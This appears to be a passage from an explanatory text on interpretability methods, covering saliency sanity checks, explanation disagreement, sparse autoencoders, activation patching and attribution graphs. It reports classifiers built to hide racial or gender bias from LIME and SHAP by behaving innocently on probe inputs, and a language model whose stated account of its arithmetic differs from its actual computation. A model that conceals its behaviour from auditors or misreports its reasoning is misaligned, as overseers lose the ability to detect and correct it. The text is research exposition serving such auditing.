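These reasons are hard to find in a large network. With 50 statements that could each be present or absent, fixing ten leaves $2^{40}$ combinations of the others, or about a trillion. One counterexample refutes a proposed reason, but no known method can quickly confirm a correct one for every network. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that this check is co-NP-complete for networks with several layers, which means it is as hard as any problem in co-NP. Deciding whether a sufficient reason of at most a given size exists is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete,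 which is probably harder still, because it requires searching through possible sets as well as checking them. Both tasks are easy for a perceptron, a network with a single layer. But finding a smallest reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, so a model that people can read may still make decisions whose shortest explanation is hard to find.

The difficulty of finding the smallest reason depends on what the guarantee covers. If the rest of the input always takes fixed baseline values, one run of the model is enough to check a proposed reason. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that finding the smallest reason is then NP-complete, a lower level of difficulty than $\Sigma_2^p$. The guarantee is also weaker, because the model's output may change if the rest of the input takes other values.

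A weaker goal is to find a reason that holds with a chosen probability over recorded inputs and is minimal, though not necessarily the smallest possible. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that fast algorithms exist for the global version of this task, which concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. For a single decision, no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, which most computer scientists doubt. Surprisingly, explaining one decision can therefore be harder than explaining the whole model.

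A strict guarantee may also be useless for a language model. If a model approves an invoice, almost any set of sentences that led to the approval could stop being enough if the rest of the context were replaced with an instruction to reject it. The only sufficient reason might therefore be nearly the entire context.

### Many internal explanations for one network

Examining a network's internals removes the limit on methods that only use queries, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the algorithm a network carries out from its weights and activations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets the field's usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs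 is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, which assigned logic gates such as AND and OR to its units. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing the activations had the effects expected under each algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

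Some of the 85 circuits probably differ only by an unnecessary connection, so there are probably fewer than 85 distinct mechanisms. It is more serious that two different algorithms passed the same causal test. The median number of circuit interpretations also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, possibly because the network had less spare capacity.

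*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example simple enough to check by hand. A network copies its input to two units, A and B, and outputs "A or B". Either unit gives the right answers without the other, so a search for the smallest working circuit finds two. Switching off A doesn't change the full network's output, but it breaks the circuit containing only A. The same is true of B, so testing the effect of each unit separately rules out both small circuits and leaves the one with A and B. The first search was ambiguous because it checked only whether a circuit reproduced the network's outputs.

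Searching for a minimal circuit by removing one unit at a time can also fail. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network that computes $r(x)-r(x)+x$ with three hidden units. For positive inputs, removing any one unit changes the output, but removing both copies of $r(x)$ does not. Removing units one at a time would therefore keep all three, even though one is enough.

In pretrained language models, too, separate sets of units can each change the same answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models questions such as who the villain is in the main character's story in *The Lion King*. Overwriting 12 selected units with their activations from a simpler question could make a model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units for each question. For some questions, two subsets with no unit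 in common could each change the preferred answer. This was true of 3 of the 10 questions where overwriting all 12 units changed the answer in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a theorem that explains why this happens. A large network has so many possible circuits that some with little overlap must produce nearly the same final numbers. If the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, small differences in those numbers don't change the answer. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found with different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable, so a researcher's choices can affect how a circuit functions as well as which units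 it includes.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, researchers can match any algorithm to any network if they may use any mapping, however complicated, between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In experiments, the match was almost perfect even for untrained networks with random weights. The mapping itself can perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

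One way to prevent this is to allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that researchers know of no pretrained language model that uses a variable stored in non-linear form. That supports the restriction, although people who mainly look for linear forms will mostly find those. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) gives conditions under which a set of internal features would depend on the model and not on the method used to find the set. The demanding condition is that any combination of the features must still be a combination of the same features after passing through the next layer.

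### What a narrower question can settle

One objection to these theorems is that they mostly concern worst cases, and real networks may be much easier to explain. The hardness proof in "Unifying Formal Explanations", for example, turns logic puzzles into networks unlike any that a company would train to pay invoices. The objection is stronger against the complexity results than against the theorem on feature scores, because Bilodeau and colleagues found similar failures in ordinary trained networks.

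They suggest another way around their theorem: deciding what one wants to know and testing it directly. Suppose a model's output can change no faster than its input, and the question is whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. Their formula implies that five runs at random values would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. For ten features changed together, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits an engineer who already suspects a few of them.

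Méloux and colleagues consider a similar reply for internal explanations, that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique account of it. If two accounts of the third call both predict that a certain edit will stop duplicate payments, the company can try the edit without choosing between them. If the accounts implied different edits, the company would have to choose, and it could test both edits on invoices that neither account was built from.

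## Tests in which the right answer is known

Nobody knows why the third call approved the duplicate invoice, so the company has nothing to check an explanation against. Researchers have the same difficulty with almost any trained network, and many of them deal with it by building cases where they set part of the answer themselves. They may erase everything a network has learned, in which case an explanation of what it learned ought to change. Or they may train a network to rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, in which case an explanation ought to point to the tag. They still don't know the rest of the answer, such as how the network recognises the tag.

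### Destroying what the network has learned

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's answer. They reasoned that such a map can help find faults in a network only if it depends on the network's weights. In one test, they replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output back to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. In another, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

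Plain gradient maps changed a great deal in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which works like gradient saliency but discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers the researchers had randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Guided backpropagation draws much the same outline of a bird for a network that has learned nothing as for a trained one, so the outline is poor evidence of why the trained network answered "bird", even though it looks like a sensible reason.

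Integrated gradients was harder to judge. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, the bird was still visible in its maps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score was still similar. When the ranking took plus and minus signs into account, its correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 0, 1, 1 and 0, the baseline is black, and the network just multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Integrated gradients then scores each pixel as its brightness times its weight. If the two middle weights are 0.5 and −0.3 after training, the scores are 0, 0.5, −0.3 and 0. With random middle weights of −0.2 and 0.6, they are 0, −0.2, 0.6 and 0. Both maps highlight the middle pixels, because black pixels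 score zero whatever the weights are, and the rank correlation without signs is 0.78. With signs it is −1, because both middle scores change sign. In a large image, about half the signs would match by chance, so the correlation with signs would be near zero. Integrated gradients therefore passes or fails the test depending on how similarity is measured, and a person looking at the maps would probably ignore signs.

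Others repeated the tests on text as well as images. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, on images, every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomisation.

The choice of task also affects whether a method passes. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld made images that each contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good map should therefore highlight the object the network was trained to name. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted that object and its maps looked different for a random network. Plain gradients passed too, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method. An ordinary photograph usually has one main object, and a map that outlines whatever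 is there will look much the same for a trained network and a random one. The failure in 2018 may therefore be partly a result of the photographs.

A worse problem is that a useless method can pass. A program that ignored the network and coloured the pixels at random would produce unrelated maps for the trained and randomised networks, which counts as a pass.

### Planting a reason for the network to use

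When researchers plant the reason for a network's decision, they can check where an explanation points as well as whether it changes. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who receives a network for reading X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They created networks with this kind of flaw by adding a signal to every training image of one class. The signal was a tag, stripes or a blurred background, and the images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs.

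Planting a signal in the data doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, so they measured this separately:

$$P\big(f(x+c)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $x+c$ is the same image with the signal added, and $j$ is the class paired with the signal in training. The formula gives the probability that adding the signal switches the answer to $j$. The researchers counted a network as reliant on the signal if this probability was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

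They then compared each method's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On their scale, two random images score close to 0, and anything above 0.75 is a close match.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad, an average of gradients over noisy copies | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
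| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The scores for networks that rely on the tag look encouraging, but some methods also highlighted the tag when the network ignored it. For dogs, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the network used it. Guided backpropagation, which did worst in the 2018 tests, scored highest for finding the tag when networks relied on it, but on the hand X-rays it also highlighted the tag most strongly when the network ignored it.

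These figures come from images that contain the tag. An engineer who has only clean images would need to find some other sign of the problem in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of clean images from reliant and normal networks and concluded that the methods did not reveal an unknown signal. Their numbers don't clearly support this, since the similarity for three of the four methods was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own scale. But the engineer has no normal network to compare with, and an unusual map of a clean image can't point to a tag that isn't there. With the blurred background, every method struggled even when the researchers knew what to look for.

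They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible planted signals. For a classifier that relied on a planted signal, people who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4, with or without the warning. Among people who saw SmoothGrad maps or a list of influential training images, the median was 3 in both groups. With TCAV, which tests how much the predictions depend on a concept that the user names, the median was 3 without the warning and 2 with it, the only case in which participants rejected the faulty classifier. The explanations made people more cautious, but the median for the sound classifier was also 3 among people who saw the list of training images.

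*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to reveal the signal even when the user doesn't know what it is. It proposes a measure for comparing methods of every type in that situation. In a similar experiment on text, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, Bastings and colleagues found that a method's success depended on the task and on the planted signal.

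The warning matters more to the payment company than the ranking of methods does. Its engineers suspect the remarks about trust and urgency because anyone reading the context would notice them. If the network was responding to the invoice's layout instead, nobody would think to test layout as a concept, as with the blurred background.

### A model built to mislead its examiner

Someone who sells a model may have reasons to hide how it decides. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that decided real cases entirely by race or gender, using data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. LIME and SHAP run a model on altered cases, many of which look unlike any real case. The classifiers ignored race and gender on these altered cases, so the explanations described that unbiased behaviour.

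LIME ranked a harmless feature first in every test case for defendants and communities, and in 91% of cases for loan applicants. SHAP was harder to mislead. When the innocent behaviour depended on one feature, race or gender lost first place in 84% of cases for defendants, 85% for applicants and 100% for communities. When it depended on two features, the figures for defendants and communities were only 67% and 71%. These results are weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction that neither method flagged race or gender as important for any test case. The classifiers designed to mislead SHAP also agreed with the openly biased ones on only 75% to 91% of real cases, so hiding the bias changed some real decisions.

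*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a method meant to resist such classifiers. The weakness can also arise without deliberate deception, because a model may behave unusually when sentences are missing from its context.

### When explanations disagree

Slack and colleagues found that the classifiers they had designed to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP, which might suggest running several methods and trusting what they agree on. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists in American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

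To measure disagreement, the researchers compared the $k$ highest-scoring features from two methods. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two sets of features, their agreement is

$$\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

A stricter version counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, strict agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For a network that classified defendants by risk, agreement on the top five features was higher, but there were only seven features, and two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same large regions of a picture, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

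Unlike the tests with planted signals, these experiments have no known right answer, so they can't show which method was wrong. Possibly none was, since the methods measure different things, as they did for the invoice. But a user who reads every score as "how much this mattered" has to choose between the methods.

Krishna and colleagues then gave 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, pairs of explanations for the same decision and studied how they chose between them. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of its disagreements with other methods, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7.0%. None of the most common reasons involved checking the explanation against the model. Participants said that a method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23%).

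The paper also reports that 86% of responses to a final question about participants' own work either gave an arbitrary rule of thumb for resolving disagreements or showed no idea how to resolve them. That figure matches 12 of the 14 people who said they had encountered disagreements in their work. The other two suggested measuring faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between methods, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, as would happen if a classifier misled both LIME and SHAP. This training also can't help the payment company, which needs to explain the model that has already made the mistake.

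### The same tests on newer tools

Researchers studying language models now often look for features inside the network instead of scoring its input. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a very large dictionary. Since the true features are unknown, researchers usually ask whether each feature the autoencoder finds is easy to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomisation test to this practice in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

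The researchers used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made copies with random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original models and the random copies. Another language model then read passages that activated a feature, described the feature, and used the description to judge which words in other passages would activate it. In the largest model, features from the random copy scored about as well as features from the trained network. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that represented the same word with new random numbers each time it appeared. In the smallest models, the random copies scored noticeably lower than the trained networks.

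A random network can do this well because it still represents the same word in a consistent way. Some of the features in the random copies responded only to "small" or only to "tasks", and such a feature is very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on word or word-piece $t$. A feature that responds only to "small" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks entropy rose in later layers, and some features covered many words and were still easy to describe. The random copies showed no such rise. The trained networks therefore did contain more abstract features, but the average description score hid the difference. An engineer who finds an easily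 described "urgent" feature in the payment model would need to check that it responds to urgency and not just to the word.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created activations whose true features they knew. They invented 3,200 features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and made each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the results, with the dictionary size and the number of active features set to the correct values. For each true feature $f_i$, they then found the most similar learned direction $d_j$:

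$$\max_j\frac{f_i\cdot d_j}{\lVert f_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means the autoencoder found the exact direction. When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of them found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

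The researchers then made a few features common and most rare, as in real networks. All four kinds accounted for about 71% of the variation. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the others recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. This is discouraging for the invoice example, because a feature for "this number matches an earlier payment" would probably be rare in ordinary text.

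Korznikov and colleagues compared autoencoders fully trained on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, with versions in which they had fixed some parts at random values. They report that these baselines match the trained versions on four standard tests, but this is true mainly of the least restricted baseline, in which each feature's direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. That baseline accounted for 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the trained version, and did as well or better on a test of editing facts in the model. When the directions could not move at all, the baseline accounted for 58% of the variation and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the editing test instead of 0.72 to 0.74.

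One test failed to distinguish even fixed directions from learned ones. It picks the single feature that best predicts a property of a text, such as whether a review is positive. Fixed and learned directions both reached an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match almost any property by chance. The researchers present these results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders. That seems right, since the trained features did better on some measures.

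### From a planted cause to a natural one

When researchers invent the features, they know what the activations contain but not what a network does with them. To test an explanation of the computation itself, they need a network whose circuit they already know. The counting and negating networks for the invoice formula are very small examples. A method passes if it distinguishes the two, as setting their ReLU units to zero did. But a circuit written by hand is much tidier than one produced by training, so success on it is a modest achievement.

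The payment company could run a more useful test on its own model. It could train several copies to approve any invoice that contains a certain harmless remark, train several more the same way but without that lesson, and give all of them to an investigator who doesn't know which are which. The company could use the formula for the hospital tag to confirm which copies rely on the remark. Suppose the investigator's method flags the remark in 90% of the copies that rely on it and in 60% of those that don't. If a copy had a 50% chance of relying on the remark before the test, a flag would raise that chance to only 60%. If the method flagged the remark in just 5% of the copies that don't rely on it, a flag would raise the chance to about 95%.

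A method that misses the planted remark, or flags it just as often when the model ignores it, is unfit for this purpose. Finding the remark doesn't guarantee that a method will work on the real invoice. RecordRoute, the word counter for faulty traces, was much better at finding deliberately inserted errors than naturally occurring ones. Planted causes are also unusually strong, because a signal must be strong to change more than 85% of answers. The approval of the duplicate may have depended on a combination of trust, urgency and the invoice's layout, none of them strong enough to change the answer alone.

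## Measuring and changing activity inside the network

The payment company still doesn't know whether the model, in its third call, failed to compare the two invoice numbers or compared them but gave more weight to trust and urgency. Both faults can lead to the same outputs, but they should produce different activations. If the company runs the model on its own machines, it can record those activations. It can also change some of them partway through a forward pass and see how that affects the answer. A company that uses a model through a provider's API usually can't do either.

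### What a probe can show

To look for the duplicate check with a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, the company could run the model on 1,000 invoices, half of them duplicates, and save the activations $h$ from one layer at the last token of each context. It would then fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes out close to 1 for duplicates and close to 0 for the others.

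If the probe classifies 95% of new invoices correctly, that layer contains information that distinguishes duplicates, but that information may not be the match itself. If most duplicates in the sample came from a few careless suppliers, the probe could do well just by recognising the suppliers. The company can prevent this by pairing each duplicate with a copy that differs in one digit of the invoice number. Even a probe that detects the match perfectly doesn't show that later layers use it, which is a harder problem.

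In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages of prose without naming the language. They used a tool that lists the words an activation makes the model more likely to write. For a Spanish passage, the list included "Spanish" about equally often in four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switched languages partway through. They then replaced the activity for "Spanish" with activity for "French". The model now called the language French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

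Reading the activations alone would have shown the same evidence of "Spanish" in all four tasks. Replacing that activity showed that only two of the tasks, naming the language and choosing an author, depended on it. The model must also have stored the language in some other form, since it kept writing Spanish after the replacement.

### Copying activations from one run to another

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. Suppose that in the clean run, where the context leaves out the remarks about trust and urgency, the call correctly rejects the duplicate invoice. For the corrupted run, the company changes one digit of the invoice number in the record of the earlier payment, so the invoice is no longer a duplicate and the call approves it. The company then repeats the corrupted run, but replaces the activations at one layer and one token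 with those it saved from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual.

To measure the effect, the company can subtract the network's raw score for "approve" from its raw score for "reject". (These scores, called logits, are what the network converts into probabilities.) A positive result favours rejection. The usual summary of a patch is the share of the difference that it restores:

$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}$$

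Suppose the result is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch. The share is then $(2.5+2)/(4+2)=0.75$. A patch with no effect would give 0, and one that fully restored the clean result would give 1.

The 0.75 means that copying this activity moved the result three quarters of the way from the corrupted run to the clean one. The activity must therefore have carried information about the changed digit in a form that later layers could use. The score doesn't mean that three quarters of the computation takes place there, or that the patch would work on 75% of invoices. The same information passes through many layers in turn, so other places in the network could also score 0.75, and the scores needn't add up to 1.

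The share of the difference that a patch restores also depends on the scale. If "approve" and "reject" are the only possible answers, the three results correspond to rejection probabilities of 98%, 12% and 92%. Measured in probabilities, the same patch restores 93% of the difference between the first two.

Copying activity from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the call needed that activity. If the network keeps a second copy of the information elsewhere, the result may stay close to 4, even though the original patch had a large effect. Corrupting the input by changing one digit isolates the match, whereas deleting the whole payment record would also remove the supplier, date and amount.

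The company can then run the context that caused the mistake, including its remarks about trust and urgency, with and without the changed digit. If the activity at the place the company found is the same in both runs, the network probably didn't detect the match there. The company should check other layers and tokens before relying on that result, because the longer context may have moved the comparison elsewhere. If the activity differs as it did for the plain invoice, the network detected the match and something later outweighed it. In that case, strengthening the activity should push the answer towards rejection.

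### From units to features

Patching a whole layer at one token changes thousands of numbers at once, which may carry much more than the match. Single units are often too small a target, because superposition spreads a feature across many of them. Researchers therefore look for features with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations $h$ in two steps:

$$a=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+c$$

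Each number in $a$ measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training makes $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible while penalising active features, so that only a few of them describe each token. Someone then labels each feature by reading passages that activate it. The tests with random networks showed that a feature can be easy to label even if the model didn't learn it.

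A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network computes the next activations from them. A transcoder has a similar form, but it takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. It usually replaces an MLP layer, which, unlike an attention layer, processes each token's information separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion weights and found them at least as good as sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation. Since transcoders replace the layer's computation with features, a researcher can calculate how strongly one feature contributes to another in a later layer.

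### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use these calculations to draw a diagram of how a model chose one token on one prompt, which they call an attribution graph. They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the activations $x^\ell$ at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one:

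$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^\ell\big),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}a^k$$

Here $\hat y^\ell$ is the predicted output of MLP layer $\ell$, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

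Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model. On an 18-layer test model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the test included only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Agreement on half the prompts isn't enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers adjust the replacement to fit the prompt they are studying. They measure the transcoder's error at each layer and token and add it back as an error node. They also copy the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, from the original run and keep them fixed. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes this local replacement model from the full one, which lacks these corrections. The corrections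 guarantee that the local version gives exactly the original output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two models use the same mechanism.

The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. The edge from a feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. With the attention patterns and a few scaling factors fixed, the total input to $t$ is simply the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives $2\times0.6=1.2$ from a "Texas" feature, $3\times0.4=1.2$ from a "capital" feature and 0.3 from an error node. Its input is 2.7. If its threshold is 2, it is active, but it would switch off if either feature were missing. The 0.3 remains unexplained,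 because error nodes have no incoming edges to trace back.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output along every path, then remove the weakest nodes and edges. Their usual settings keep about a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains around 20% less of the behaviour. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that features and tokens accounted for all the important inputs. The score was 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

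The graph describes only the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original model. The researchers suppress a group of features in the original and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the predicted influence and the measured effect had a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers. The experiments kept the attention patterns fixed, so they could not show whether the changes affected where the model attends.

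Other researchers can now do this on open models with *circuit-tracer*, a free program that builds the graphs and runs the interventions for models that already have transcoders. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have worked together to replicate and extend this research.

### A state capital and a sum

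*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

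Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the features for saying a capital, as expected from the graph. The researchers then ran a similar prompt about Oakland, copied its California features into the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas ones. The model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a drop in the probability of "Austin", because damage to almost any part of the network might lower that probability, but very few changes would make the model answer "Sacramento".

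In another example, the model added 36 and 59. The graph showed two main paths in parallel. One estimated the sum as somewhere near 92. The other computed the last digit, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promote answers ending in 5. Together they produced 95. A person using the schoolbook method would instead add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

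Ameisen and colleagues tested the same paths by changing the features. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path was disrupted but the estimate stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The last digit would fit if the model were now adding 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given a last digit of 2. The experiments therefore support the separation into two paths more clearly than they support any exact account of the arithmetic.

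When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. The reply was partly right, since the model did look up the last digit of 6 + 9, but the graph contained an approximate sum instead of the carrying that the reply described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and to do addition by a separate process.

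### Where the graphs fail

These are examples in which the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they chose to try. Even then, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. A trained person can sometimes find the main mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, but the interventions take more time. That much work is reasonable for investigating one expensive mistake, but not for explaining every payment.

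For the duplicate invoice, the fixed attention patterns are probably the most serious limitation. Ameisen and colleagues describe a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The model can do this by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. The graph showed only that the earlier "Sally" made "Sally" more likely at the end. It didn't show why the model attended to that word, which was the interesting part. Comparing an invoice number with one in an earlier record probably depends on attention in a similar way, so a graph for the third call might show a "duplicate" feature contributing to rejection without showing how the network found the match.

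The graph could also leave out the fault itself, because it includes only active features. If the network approved the invoice because a "duplicate" feature never switched on, that feature would be missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing two similar prompts and examining every feature active in either one. The company could compare its invoice with a duplicate that the network correctly rejects.

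A cross-layer transcoder can also make a long computation look short. On a prompt that compared Zagreb and Croatia with Copenhagen, a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph combined them into features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid a later stage in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. If the original model used that stage, the simpler graph was less faithful.

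### Networks with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to examine. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had very few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, which had two possible next tokens, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do the task. To remove a unit, they replaced its activation with its average over ordinary text.

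The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for this had 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer used one unit to detect a quotation mark and another to record whether it was single or double. A later attention head found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the text. Keeping only this circuit preserved performance, while removing it from the full network severely damaged performance.

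In another task, the model had to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averaged a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The full model made that mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability, which suggests that dense models may use a similar method. A list of influential tokens would not have led the researchers to this test.

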